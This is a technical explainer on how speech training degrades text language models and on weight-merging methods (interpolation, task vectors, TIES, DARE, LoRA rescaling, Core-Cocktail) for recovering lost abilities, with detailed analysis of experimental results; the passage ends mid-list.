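# Merging speech-tuned weights with the original text model to restore lost abilities

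## How speech training changes a text model, and what merging does to the weights

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Everything it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers it applies to its input, layer by layer. A *base model* has learned to continue text and little else. An *instruction-tuned model* has been trained further on requests and suitable replies, and most of its readiness to follow written instructions and decline harmful ones comes from that training. Systems that listen and talk usually start from either kind of text model. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Textual Capability Degradation in Speech LLMs via Parameter Importance Analysis*, describe adapting an existing text model as the dominant approach.

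The model this training produces, called the speech-tuned model, often handles written tasks worse than the original text model did. Such a loss is called catastrophic forgetting. Developers can counter it with replay, which mixes examples of earlier kinds of data into the new training. But replay makes training longer, and Yano, Suzuki and Watanabe (2026) point out in *Adapting Text LLMs to Speech via Multimodal Depth Up-Scaling* that most publishers of open models do not release the text they trained them on. Merging needs neither that text nor further training, because it computes one set of weights from two or more trained models by arithmetic. Averaging the speech-tuned weights with the original ones moves them part of the way back to their original values, which developers hope will restore text ability faster than it reduces speech ability.

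### Two ways of adding speech

A text model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token in a table to get a row of numbers called an embedding, and the rest of the network works on these embeddings. A recording is a continuous wave that is not already divided into tokens, so something has to turn it into the same kind of embeddings.

One way to add speech to a text model leaves its vocabulary unchanged. A speech encoder, a separate network already trained on recordings, turns the sound into a sequence of vectors. A smaller network, the adapter, then converts these into vectors that the text model can take in place of token embeddings. The resulting system takes in speech but answers in text. According to the survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025), developers usually keep the encoder fixed and train the adapter from scratch, sometimes together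 with the text model. *SALMONN* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this type. It connects one encoder for speech and another for other sounds to Vicuna, an instruction-tuned text model with 13 billion weights, through an adapter that turns thirty seconds of audio into 88 vectors. Tang, Yu and colleagues froze both encoders and Vicuna, and trained only the adapter and a small add-on to Vicuna, about 33 million weights in all.

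The alternative is to turn speech into tokens, like text. The common method, as *Beyond Encoder Fusion* (2026) describes it, is to compute features of the recording with an encoder, sort them into a fixed number of clusters, remove immediate repetitions, and sometimes combine frequent sequences into longer units. Each cluster becomes a new token in the model's vocabulary. Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Mitigation Strategies for Catastrophic Forgetting in End-to-End Training*, added 10,000 such tokens to a Llama model. The larger vocabulary can be the only change to the architecture, as it was in *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training* (2025). Because the model can now predict speech tokens as well as read them, a separate network (a vocoder) can turn its output into sound.

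Either way, developers next train the model on speech tasks. They start with speech recognition, which turns speech into text, and may then add speech synthesis and answering spoken questions. Some developers adjust all of the text model's weights, while others use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weight matrices and learns a small update to add to each.

### Why text ability suffers

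Training adjusts weights to reduce the error on the training examples, so if those are all speech, damage to written tasks goes unmeasured. Speech data also cover a narrow range of subjects. In *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025) sorted text and speech collections into 64 subject domains and found the speech concentrated in a few of them. They measured forgetting as the statistical distance between the original and speech-tuned models' next-word predictions on the same written text. With the standard training objective, this distance grew as they added more of the narrow speech data, although average scores on text tests fell only slightly. Wang and colleagues estimated how much each weight matters to written answers by how much the error would rise if that weight were zero. After speech training, the middle and last few layers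 mattered less. Two gentler training methods, LoRA and smaller steps for the most important layers, reduced both this shift and the loss of text ability. This fits their explanation that the shift causes the loss, but gentler training would probably reduce both even if neither caused the other.

How much a model forgets depends heavily on the training. Yano and colleagues trained SmolLM2-1.7B, a small base model, on 48,000 hours of English speech recognition with no text mixed in, and its average over eight written tests fell from 69.0 to 36.5 percent. Using LoRA with an unusually large update did not prevent the loss, and the average fell to 33.4 percent. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on spoken requests paired with written replies. This task was much closer to what the model already did, and accuracy on one set of written questions fell only from 58.7 to 55.7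 percent.

The learning rate also affects how much a model forgets. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) taught three speech recognisers five Chinese dialects by adjusting the text part of each network. When they raised the learning rate tenfold, two of the three learned the dialects about as well as before but permanently lost more of their Mandarin. So a model's weights can change more than the new skill requires. In *PEFT-Arena*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found the same in text models tuned on mathematics and medicine, where training often moved the weights past the point that best balanced new and old ability. When that happens, moving the weights slightly back toward their starting values should sacrifice little of the new ability.

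### Interpolation and task vectors

The simplest merge is interpolation, a weighted average of two models' weights. Write θ₀ for the original text model's weights, θ₁ for the speech-tuned model's, and w for the share given to the tuned model:

merged = (1 − w)·θ₀ + w·θ₁

At w = 0 this is the original model and at w = 1 the tuned one. Multiplying out and collecting the terms in w gives the same thing in another form:

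merged = θ₀ + w·(θ₁ − θ₀)

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) calls the difference in brackets the *task vector*. This vector records how far and in which direction training moved each weight. Interpolating therefore means starting from the original model and applying only a fraction of the change.

If a single weight was 0.40 before speech training and 0.70 after it, its entry in the task vector is 0.30. At w = 0.5 the merged weight is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.55, or equally 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.55. At w = 0.9 it is 0.67. A merge repeats this calculation for each of the billions of weights that the two models share, with the same w unless someone chooses different values for different layers.

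The second form is more flexible because it can add changes from several sources to one model. Ilharco and colleagues added the task vectors of two image-classification tasks to one network, which kept on average 98.9 percent of the accuracy of two models tuned separately for those tasks. Subtracting the task vector of a text model tuned on toxic comments cut the share of toxic output from 4.8 to 0.8 percent. Subtracting a base text model's weights from those of its instruction-tuned version gives an *instruction vector*, which can be added to a speech-tuned base model that never had instruction training.

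### Why the average of two networks can work

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks generally destroys the abilities of both. The units within a layer have no fixed order, so two networks that compute the same function may store the same feature in different units, and averaging their weights mixes unrelated features. Fine-tuning avoids this problem. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that training from finished weights tends to leave each unit in its old role, so weights in the same position still serve the same function. Models with a common starting point often show *linear mode connectivity*, meaning that the error along the straight line between their weights never rises much above that of the worse model. A speech-tuned model and its original text model are especially closely related, because the speech-tuned model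 started from the text model's weights.

Suppose that the curvature of the text error is at most K in any direction, and that the original model is close to a minimum of that error. Then the merged model's text error exceeds the original's by at most ½·K·w²·‖τ‖², where ‖τ‖ is the length of the task vector. If the speech-tuned model is also close to a minimum of the speech error, a corresponding bound holds for speech, with (1 − w)² in place of w². At w = 0.5, each bound is a quarter of its maximum between the two models, so the merge can lose much less than half of either ability. Song and Zheng state a similar bound for the midpoint of two models. These bounds are too loose to predict test scores, and they grow with the square of the distance between the models. After long training they may be too large to be useful, and the survey warns that connectivity can fail once tuning has moved the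 weights far from their starting point.

The idea was first tried at scale on image models. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) worked with CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. Tuning CLIP on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, raised its accuracy there but made it less reliable on sketches and other unfamiliar kinds of picture. Interpolating between the original and tuned weights, a method they named WiSE-FT, improved accuracy on the unfamiliar pictures by 4 to 6 percentage points over earlier methods and raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. They recommended w = 0.5 when there is no better information to guide the choice, and this is still the usual default. CLIP classified pictures both before and after tuning, whereas a text model that learns to process speech takes a new kind of input and sometimes produces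 a new kind of output.

### Weights with no counterpart

Merging does arithmetic on weights that are in the same position in both models, so *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) defines it for models of the same architecture. A speech-tuned model shares only part of its architecture with the original text model.

| Part of the speech-tuned model | Counterpart in the original text model | What a merge can do |
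|---|---|---|
| Attention and feed-forward layers | The same layers before speech training | Interpolate |
| Embedding and output rows for text tokens | The same rows | Interpolate |
| Embedding and output rows for speech tokens | None | Keep the trained values |
| Speech encoder | None | Keep the trained values |
| Adapter | None | Keep the trained values |

Treating the missing numbers as zeros would not solve the problem, because at w = 0.5 it would halve every speech embedding, and the original model adds no knowledge of speech to make up for that. Ilharco and colleagues chose models whose tuning added no new weights, and left open the case in which only the shared weights can be merged, as with speech models.

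The merge leaves the adapter and the speech-token embeddings unchanged, so they fit the shared layers less well. They were trained to work with the speech-tuned layers, but now feed layers that have moved part of the way back to the original model. Written input uses only the text embeddings and the shared layers, and a merge with a single w moves all of these back by the same fraction. This difference is a reason to expect speech skill to suffer first as w falls, and to suffer more where training moved the shared layers a long way.

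### Lowering the LoRA factor

For models tuned with LoRA there is a shortcut. LoRA leaves an original matrix W₀ untouched and learns two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is the update. The network then computes with

W = W₀ + (α/r)·B·A

where r, the rank, sets the size of the thin matrices and α is a scaling factor fixed before training. Because α stays separate from the learned numbers, anyone can lower it afterwards. *Reasoning-Oriented Post-Training and Inference-Time LoRA Rescaling for Audio-Dependent Question Answering* (2026) does this with a model that answers questions about audio.

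Lowering α to α′ changes the matrix to W₀ + (α′/r)·B·A, which equals W₀ + (α′/α)·(α/r)·B·A. Since (α/r)·B·A is the matrix's task vector, this is interpolation with w = α′/α. The factor has to multiply the product B·A only once, because halving both A and B would leave a quarter of the update. Hsiao and colleagues trained with α = 16 and then tried 15 and 14, which are small steps back toward the original weights, with w = 0.94 and w = 0.875.

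The identity holds only for the matrices that LoRA adapts. Hsiao and colleagues also trained the embedding layer, the output layer and the last five self-attention layers in full, so lowering α partly restores the adapted matrices but leaves these layers fully tuned. Interpolating the whole trained network requires scaling the remaining changes by the same fraction. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) does this for a video-search model by shrinking the LoRA update and the change to the output head together. Methods that multiply the original matrix instead of adding to it need a different interpolation path, as Huang and colleagues show for orthogonal fine-tuning, which rotates the weights.

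Tang and colleagues saw the trade-off as early as 2023 in SALMONN, an audio language model. After training, SALMONN tended to treat unfamiliar requests as speech recognition tasks. Lowering the LoRA factor restored its ability to answer questions and tell stories about the audio, but considerably worsened its results on the tasks it was trained for.

### TIES and DARE

Two other, more elaborate merging methods recur in the speech experiments. Both were designed to combine several models tuned from the same starting model, where one model's changes may cancel another's.

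TIES, from Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, computes one task vector per tuned model and then takes three steps.

1. Trim. In each task vector, keep the largest changes and set the others to zero. The default keeps the top 20 percent, which in tests on eleven tasks performed about as well as keeping everything.
2. Choose a sign. For each weight, add up the surviving changes from all models. The sign of the total becomes the sign for that weight.
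3. Average. Take the mean of the changes that have the chosen sign, and ignore the zeros and the dissenters.

The merged change is then multiplied by a scaling factor and added to the original weights. Suppose three tuned models changed our weight of 0.40 by +0.30, −0.10 and +0.02, and that the last change is small enough to be trimmed. The other two sum to +0.20, which is positive, so only the positive change, +0.30, is kept. With a scaling factor of 1, the merged weight is 0.70. A plain average of all three changes would have been about +0.07, because the two smaller changes dilute the large one.

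With a single task vector, there are no conflicting signs to resolve. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024), which merges image-reading models with text models, notes that the sign step then does nothing. The merge becomes interpolation with the small changes removed.

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE, short for "drop and rescale". DARE sets each change in the task vector to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining changes by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, about 90 percent of the changes become zero and the rest grow tenfold. The expected change stays the same, because 0.1 × 10 = 1, and so does the expected output of each linear layer. Applying DARE to several models before merging them leaves fewer weights that more than one model changes. Yu and colleagues could remove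 90 and sometimes 99 percent of the changes with little effect on the tuned skill.

That worked because the changes were tiny, typically within 0.002, so even multiplying them by ten gave only 0.02. After continued pre-training (long further training on large amounts of raw data), Yu and colleagues found changes of around 0.03, and DARE stopped working. Speech training on tens of thousands of hours of recordings is closer to continued pre-training than to light tuning, and Yano and colleagues use the term "continued pre-training" for it. DARE with a high drop rate is therefore a doubtful choice for speech models. A low rate does less damage, since p = 0.1 enlarges the remaining changes by only 11 percent, but it also has less effect overall.

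Neither recipe reverses forgetting by itself. When applied to one speech-tuned model at full scale, both are meant to approximate that model with fewer weight changes, so an accurate approximation will have lost the same abilities. Any recovery of text ability should come mainly from using a scaling factor below 1 or from including a model from before the forgetting in the merge.

### How researchers measure what returns

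The most direct comparison puts the same questions to a model in writing and in speech. Text-to-text tests measure how much of the original ability has survived. Speech-to-text tests, with a spoken question and a written answer, also measure whether the model understands what it hears. Speech-to-speech tests add a check on whether it pronounces the answer intelligibly. Hsiao and colleagues run all three kinds of test on three sets of factual questions: LLaMA-Questions, Spoken WebQuestions and Audio Trivia QA. They score spoken answers by transcribing them with a speech recogniser and checking whether the transcript contains the right answer, so a correct but garbled reply counts as wrong.

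IFEval tests whether a model follows written instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or the use of a given keyword. A prompt may contain several such instructions. Instruction-level accuracy counts each instruction separately, while prompt-level accuracy counts a reply as correct only if it follows all of them. For example, a reply that follows two of three instructions scores two thirds at the instruction level and zero at the prompt level.

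VoiceBench is a collection of tests for voice assistants, made up largely of spoken versions of text benchmarks, including IFEval and AdvBench. Cuervo and colleagues use two sets of multiple-choice questions from it, on general knowledge and science.

AdvBench is a list of harmful requests that a safe model should decline. Researchers report either the refusal rate, which is the share of requests the model declines, or the attack success rate, which is the share it answers harmfully, where lower is safer. The two need not add up to 100 percent, because a model damaged by training or a bad merge may reply with nonsense, which is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. Such a model can have a low attack success rate even if it rarely refuses.

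## A Llama model trained in three speech stages: merging recovers little

In work presented at Interspeech in August 2025, Hsiao and colleagues trained a text model to understand and produce speech, measured how much of its ability with text it lost, and compared three remedies: merging, lowering the LoRA factor, and replay. Replay prevented most of the loss. Merging recovered a few points of accuracy at best, but the merged models stayed so close to the speech-tuned model that they are a weak test of the method.

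### The model and its three stages

Hsiao and colleagues started with Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model from Meta that accepts images as well as text, and removed its image encoder. Meta (2024) made the model by adding image layers to Llama 3.1 and left the language weights unchanged so that developers could use it in place of Llama 3.1. A text-only copy shared on Hugging Face has 8.03 billion weights and the same layers as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The original text model in this experiment is therefore, in effect, an instruction-tuned Llama with 8 billion weights, rather than the 11 billion in the model's name.

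Hsiao and colleagues added the speech tokens to its vocabulary and trained it in three stages.

1. Recognition. The model receives a written instruction, such as "Please repeat the following words:", followed by the speech tokens of a recording, and writes the transcript. The recordings come from LibriSpeech, 960 hours of people reading audiobooks aloud.
2. Synthesis. The same recordings serve in reverse. The model receives a written instruction and a written sentence, and produces the first word as text, then the speech tokens for that word, then the second word as text, and so on. Without this alternation, training often failed to converge.
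3. Spoken questions. The model hears a question, writes a transcript of it, writes the answer, and then speaks the answer in the same word-by-word alternation. The questions and answers come from Magpie-Air, a text collection that other researchers generated by prompting Llama 3 8B. Hsiao and colleagues left out subjects such as mathematics and code, which are awkward to speak aloud, and used a speech synthesiser to voice the rest.

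In all three stages they applied LoRA with rank 64 and α = 16 to the self-attention matrices. They trained other layers in full, including the embedding and output layers. Each of these has 128,256 rows for text tokens, with 4,096 numbers per row, so the two together hold more than a billion of the model's 8 billion weights.

### What the model lost, and when

After speech training, the text model's accuracy on the written LLaMA-Questions fell from 70.0 to 14.3 percent. Its accuracy fell from 61.5 to 3.6 percent on Spoken WebQuestions and from 78.9 to 6.0 percent on Audio Trivia QA. The model also stopped following written instructions reliably. On IFEval, its prompt-level accuracy fell from 67.1 to 9.2 percent and its instruction-level accuracy from 77.1 to 20.1 percent.

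The model was not good at speech either. It answered 7.3 percent of the spoken LLaMA-Questions correctly in writing and 8.0 percent aloud. Merging is supposed to lose some of a strong new skill to recover an old one, but this model had gained little skill at speech.

Most of the forgetting happened in the synthesis stage. Accuracy on written questions rose slightly during the spoken-question stage, and Hsiao and colleagues suggest that the written answers in that stage's training examples helped the model recover some of its knowledge. They do not explain why synthesis did the most damage, but a plausible reason is the form of the examples. Recognition prompts always contain speech and call for a text reply, whereas synthesis prompts are entirely written and call for reading part of the prompt aloud. After two passes through a large set of synthesis examples, the model may have treated any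 written question as something to read out. This would resemble SALMONN's tendency to transcribe when asked to do something else. Hsiao and colleagues do not describe the wrong answers, so it is unclear how much of the 56-point drop came from lost knowledge and how much from misinterpreting the task.

### A small amount of replay prevents most of the loss

For replay, Hsiao and colleagues repeated the training and mixed a random sample of every earlier dataset into each stage. They could not use Llama's own training data, so they substituted written requests and replies from Magpie-Air, assuming that text generated by a closely related model resembles that data.

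Each sample was 0.5 percent as large as the stage's own data. LibriSpeech has about 280,000 recordings, so the recognition stage gained roughly 1,400 written examples. The spoken-question stage sampled from three earlier datasets, so it grew by 1.5 percent. The samples therefore added almost no training time.

With replay, the model scored 66.3 percent on the written LLaMA-Questions at the end of training, less than 4 points below the original text model. Its prompt-level accuracy on IFEval was 47.5 percent, up from 9.2 percent but still almost 20 points below the original. Accuracy on the spoken LLaMA-Questions also rose, from 7.3 to 50.3 percent for written answers and from 8.0 to 28.7 percent for spoken ones. This makes sense because the model writes its answer before it speaks, so a fact it can no longer recall in text will also be missing from the spoken answer.

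The table lists the accuracy, in percent, for every setting that Hsiao and colleagues tested. Cells with three figures show LLaMA-Questions, Spoken WebQuestions and Audio Trivia QA, in that order.

| Setting | Text-to-text | Speech-to-text | Speech-to-speech | IFEval (prompt level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text model | 70.0 / 61.5 / 78.9 | – | – | 67.1 |
| Speech-tuned, no remedy | 14.3 / 3.6 / 6.0 | 7.3 / 1.5 / 3.1 | 8.0 / 0.8 / 1.9 | 9.2 |
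| Linear merge | 19.3 / 5.6 / 7.8 | 9.0 / 1.1 / 3.9 | 7.7 / 0.6 / 1.1 | 8.5 |
| TIES | 12.7 / 3.7 / 4.9 | 6.3 / 0.7 / 2.0 | 2.7 / 0.0 / 0.4 | 10.9 |
| DARE | 4.0 / 1.2 / 1.3 | 6.0 / 0.7 / 2.0 | 1.7 / 0.0 / 0.3 | 11.8 |
| LoRA factor 15 | 15.0 / 4.5 / 5.9 | 7.0 / 1.3 / 3.9 | 6.7 / 1.1 / 2.3 | 9.1 |
| LoRA factor 14 | 16.0 / 4.0 / 0.3 | 7.3 / 1.2 / 3.3 | 6.7 / 0.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 |
| Replay | 66.3 / 55.2 / 66.4 | 50.3 / 24.2 / 25.2 | 28.7 / 9.1 / 11.1 | 47.5 |
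| Replay, then linear merge | 68.0 / 56.4 / 68.8 | 44.7 / 19.2 / 16.3 | 16.7 / 3.6 / 5.2 | 50.3 |
| Replay, then TIES | 66.7 / 55.3 / 67.5 | 42.0 / 17.6 / 15.9 | 17.0 / 2.7 / 4.8 | 50.1 |
| Replay, then DARE | 69.3 / 53.1 / 64.0 | 40.0 / 18.4 / 14.3 | 15.7 / 3.0 / 3.8 | 43.8 |
| Replay, then LoRA factor 15 | 68.7 / 54.4 / 68.6 | 52.7 / 24.9 / 25.4 | 28.7 / 8.0 / 11.2 | 43.7 |
| Replay, then LoRA factor 14 | 68.7 / 55.3 / 66.5 | 50.7 / 25.5 / 27.2 | 28.7 / 6.9 / 11.1 | 49.0 |

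### Merging without replay

The plain linear merge was the best of the merges. It raised text-to-text accuracy on LLaMA-Questions from 14.3 to 19.3 percent, which is 15 more correct answers out of 300, and raised accuracy on the other two sets by about 2 points each. Chance is an unlikely explanation because accuracy rose on all three sets. However, the merged model still scored at least 50 points below the original text model on every set.

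Instruction following did not recover. Prompt-level accuracy on IFEval fell from 9.2 to 8.5 percent, a difference of four prompts out of 541. TIES and DARE raised it slightly, to 10.9 and 11.8 percent, but lowered almost every other score. After DARE, the model answered 4.0 percent of the written LLaMA-Questions, fewer than with no remedy.

Lowering the LoRA factor from 16 to 15 or 14 had little effect on the results. The 0.3 percent score on Audio Trivia QA with a factor of 14 is very different from the figures around it and may be a misprint.

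In the five settings that use merging or LoRA scaling without replay, 35 of the 55 scores are lower than with no remedy, 18 are higher and 2 are the same, counting both IFEval measures. For these methods, the results do not support Hsiao and colleagues' statement that all the remedies bring some improvement in almost all settings.

### Merging after replay

Applying the same linear merge after replay slightly improved text-to-text accuracy but greatly reduced speech-to-speech accuracy. On LLaMA-Questions, text-to-text accuracy rose from 66.3 to 68.0 percent (five more correct answers), while speech-to-speech accuracy fell from 28.7 to 16.7 percent (36 fewer). On Spoken WebQuestions, text-to-text accuracy rose from 55.2 to 56.4 percent and speech-to-speech accuracy fell from 9.1 to 3.6 percent. On Audio Trivia QA, text-to-text accuracy rose from 66.4 to 68.8 percent and speech-to-speech accuracy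 fell from 11.1 to 5.2 percent. Written answers to spoken questions suffered less, but their accuracy still fell by 5 to 9 points on all three sets.

LoRA scaling after replay caused almost none of this loss. With a factor of 15, text-to-text accuracy on LLaMA-Questions was 68.7 percent, slightly higher than with the linear merge, and speech-to-speech accuracy stayed at 28.7 percent. The only clear loss in speech was on Spoken WebQuestions, where speech-to-speech accuracy fell from 9.1 percent to 8.0 with a factor of 15 and to 6.9 with a factor of 14. But not all written tasks improved. Text-to-text accuracy on Spoken WebQuestions fell slightly in one setting and barely changed in the other, and prompt-level accuracy on IFEval fell by almost 4 points with a factor of 15.

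A LoRA scaling factor of 14 removes an eighth of the LoRA update, which is more than the linear merge removes from any part of the network, yet the model keeps its speech ability. So the merge probably harmed speech through the parts that LoRA scaling does not change, which are the embedding layer, the output layer and the last five self-attention layers. The output layer is an obvious candidate. Neither the original text model nor the model from the recognition stage was trained to produce speech tokens, yet together they had a combined weight of 5 percent in the merge. If Hsiao and colleagues averaged the speech-token rows along with everything else, which they do not specify, they mixed in some rows that had no training in speech output. They did not try a merge that left these layers alone, which might have harmed speech much less.

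### How close the merges were to the speech-tuned model

Hsiao and colleagues averaged four sets of weights, the original ones and those saved at the end of each stage, instead of interpolating only between the original and final models.

merged = 0.02·θ₀ + 0.03·θ_rec + 0.05·θ_syn + 0.90·θ_final

The original text model thus had a share of 2 percent. To see what this does, write δ_rec, δ_syn and δ_q for the changes made during the recognition, synthesis and spoken-question stages. Each saved model contains the changes from its own stage and from all earlier stages, so the merge works out as

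merged = θ₀ + 0.98·δ_rec + 0.95·δ_syn + 0.90·δ_q

The synthesis stage caused most of the forgetting, and the merge keeps 95 percent of what that stage changed. The merge removes the most from the spoken-question stage, during which accuracy on written questions had slightly improved. Even in theory, this should recover little, because under a simple quadratic approximation of interpolation, about 90 percent of the extra error on text remains at w = 0.95.

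TIES and DARE brought the weights no closer to the original text model. Hsiao and colleagues gave the three stages weights of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.90, kept 90 percent of the changes in each, and used the original text model only as the baseline for measuring those changes. Leaving aside the trimming and the sign conflicts, this applies the recognition changes in full, 96 percent of the synthesis changes and 90 percent of the spoken-question changes. DARE probably did poorly on written questions because it drops changes at random. Dropping only 10 percent of them seems to have been enough to do harm, which is not the case in lightly tuned text models. This suggests that speech training had changed some weights a great deal.

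Hsiao and colleagues tried only two LoRA factors because of their computing budget, and both left more than a billion fully trained weights unchanged. They report no merge near the usual default of w = 0.5, and no sweep (a series of merges with steadily larger shares of the original). The experiment therefore shows that a very small step back toward the original text model recovers very little, but it doesn't show what a large step would do.

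### Whether a larger step would have helped

SALMONN gives some reason to think so. Tang and colleagues trained it with a LoRA factor of 4.0, and its lost abilities returned suddenly when they lowered the factor to about 2.0. Halving the factor used by Hsiao and colleagues would have given 8. DeSTA (2024), another speech model that cannot generate speech, also has a factor that adjusts LoRA's strength at test time, and Hsiao and colleagues cite both systems as precedents for the method. DeSTA starts from Llama 2 7B Chat and applies LoRA only to some of the attention matrices.

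However, SALMONN is an easier case. Tang and colleagues trained its text model only through LoRA, so halving the LoRA factor moved every change to the text model halfway back. SALMONN also answers only in text, so it has no new output tokens for a merge to disturb. Its problem was mostly failing to recognise the task, since a little further training also restored the lost abilities. Tang and colleagues used the model with the reduced factor to write twelve stories about audio clips, then trained the model with the full factor on them for twelve steps. The share of spoken questions that it treated as questions rose from 29 to 98 percent, and its accuracy on them rose from 19 to 41 percent. Transcription errors on LibriSpeech did not increase.

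An experiment on shopping recommendations is a closer match for the Llama experiment, because its model also had to produce tokens that the original text model had never seen. In *ORBIT*, Verma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) added tokens that stand for products to an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model with 1 billion weights, then trained it to predict a customer's next purchase from earlier ones. Within the first 2,000 of 50,000 training steps, its scores on eight written tests fell to about the level of guessing.

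Verma and colleagues then ran the sweep that the speech experiment lacks. They interpolated between the original and final weights at a range of values of w, and found none at which the model was good at both written tasks and recommendations. They think the model had already forgotten so much by the end of training that averaging came too late. Their training was harsher than the speech training, with a peak learning rate of 0.02 instead of 0.00001, although the two groups used different optimisers, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

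The speech results also make it unlikely that merging could restore this model's lost abilities without badly damaging its speech. After replay, a merge that kept 90 to 98 percent of each stage's changes cut speech-to-speech accuracy on LLaMA-Questions by 12 points. Merging every layer at w = 0.5 would very probably have left the model unable to speak. Written answers to spoken questions were less sensitive to merging, so a model that takes spoken input but answers only in text could perhaps be merged further toward the original weights.

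### Replay against merging in other models

Replay may have done better only because the merges were so mild. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, compared the two methods on text models, where there are no new tokens to complicate the results. They continued training Nemotron and Qwen models on legal or German text, and measured how well each model learned the new material and how much its error on general text increased. One baseline merged the original model with a model trained without replay.

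When the share of replayed examples stayed fixed throughout training, models trained with a larger share forgot less but also learned less of the new material. Thede and colleagues' method instead chooses the share during training. It scores each new example by how much the model still has to learn from it and each old example by how much worse the model has become at it, then trains on the examples with the highest scores. In the Nemotron experiments, merged models learned more of the new material than models trained with this method only when they also forgot substantially more. So replay also compares well with merging in text models, at least when the aim is to keep old abilities.

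In the same experiments, Thede and colleagues used Nemotron's data for replay with Qwen, whose developers have not released its original training data. This still reduced forgetting considerably, although the adaptive method's lead over fixed replay on written tests was smaller than with a model's own data. Magpie-Air also worked as a substitute in Hsiao and colleagues' experiments.

Other speech researchers now tend to combine replay with other methods. *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* (2026) reports that replaying text alone improves a speech model's factual accuracy, and that distillation, which trains the speech model to make the same text predictions as the original text model, improves it further. *Rethinking Continual Learning for Speech and Audio* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such combinations as normal practice in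 training large audio language models, where developers may freeze the text model for part of the training, replay text and use distillation.

All of these measures must be applied during speech training, as must the method Yano and colleagues propose, which needs no text data. They inserted new layers into a frozen text model and trained only those layers and the speech-token embeddings. With layers designed for speech recognition, their model with 1.7 billion original weights transcribed at least as accurately as a fully tuned one, and its average score on written tests fell by less than 7 points, about a fifth of the loss from full tuning. Removing the new layers restores the original text model exactly. However, they trained it only for speech recognition, so it is not known whether the method works as well for a model that must also speak.

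Merging's main practical advantage is that it can be applied to a finished speech-tuned model, when it is too late to add replay or new layers. It can also be done during training. After their sweep failed, Verma and colleagues tracked the distance between the current and original weights throughout training. Whenever it passed a set limit, they averaged the two sets equally, leaving out the new product tokens, and continued training. The model kept substantial ability in both written tasks and recommendations, and did better on the two together than with the other methods they tried. Because training continues after each merge, the new tokens can adjust to the changed layers, which they can't do when merging is the last step.

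## Alibaba's voice models: merging halfway through training

Researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba also merge during training, but only once. They train a text model on speech at a high learning rate, combine its weights with the original ones, and continue training at a low rate. They call this Core-Cocktail training and have used it for the voice systems DrVoice, Fun-Audio-Chat and Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime. Fun-Audio-Chat can speak, and it follows spoken instructions much better than other open models of its size. So an equal average with the original weights need not ruin a speaking model if training continues afterwards. How much the merge contributes is still unclear, because none of the three papers compares otherwise identical training runs with and without it.

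### The learning-rate problem

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. In *Fun-Audio-Chat Technical Report*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) write that at a high rate the model forgets more of what the text model knew, while at a low rate it learns speech slowly and may stop improving. Core-Cocktail uses both rates. The high-rate stage teaches speech quickly, the merge reverses part of the damage, and the low-rate stage finishes the training without moving the weights far.

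Chen and colleagues do not publish the measurements behind this dilemma. A high learning rate is also not always necessary. In the experiments on Chinese dialects described earlier, two of three speech recognisers learned about as well at a tenth of the rate and forgot less Mandarin.

### The merge comes from LM-Cocktail

The merging step comes from earlier work on text models. *LM-Cocktail* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tuned a separate copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat, an instruction-tuned model, on each of nine tasks. It averaged each copy's weights with the original's at w = 0.5 and tested each merged model on thirty tasks.

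One copy learned to sort news articles by topic. Its score on that task rose from 40.8 to 94.4 percent, but its average on the other 29 tasks fell from 46.8 to 38.6. After the merge, it scored 94.5 percent on news, and its average on the other tasks recovered to 47.7, slightly above the original model's. Merging worked much less well for a copy tuned to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. It lowered the copy's score on that task from 85.8 to 73.8 percent and raised its average on the other tasks only from 36.5 to 39.6, compared with 47.1 for the original model.

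Merging raised the average score on the other tasks for all nine copies, and for seven of them the new average was higher than the original model's. It lowered the score on the new task for two copies. These results are better than those of any merge in the Llama speech experiment, but the problem was also easier. Both the original and the tuned models read and wrote text, so the merge had no adapter or speech-token embedding to disturb.

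Xiao and colleagues merged after training had finished. Alibaba's researchers moved the merge to the middle of training.

### How Alibaba trained Fun-Audio-Chat

Fun-Audio-Chat, released in December 2025, produces text and speech at the same time. An encoder and an adapter turn the user's speech into vectors for the language model. To produce speech, the language model runs five times per second, each time passing its final internal state to two output components. One predicts a piece of text, and the other, a separate network called the speech refined head, generates five speech tokens. Much of the speech generation therefore happens outside the layers that Fun-Audio-Chat shares with its original text model.

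Chen and colleagues built the smaller version from Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights that reads both text and images. They built the larger one from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a text model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights at a time. They do not say whether either model had already received instruction training, which matters because merging can only restore abilities that the original model had.

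The training has five steps.

1. Alignment. They freeze the language model and train the encoder, the adapter and the speech head on speech paired with text. The language model cannot forget anything at this stage because its weights do not change.
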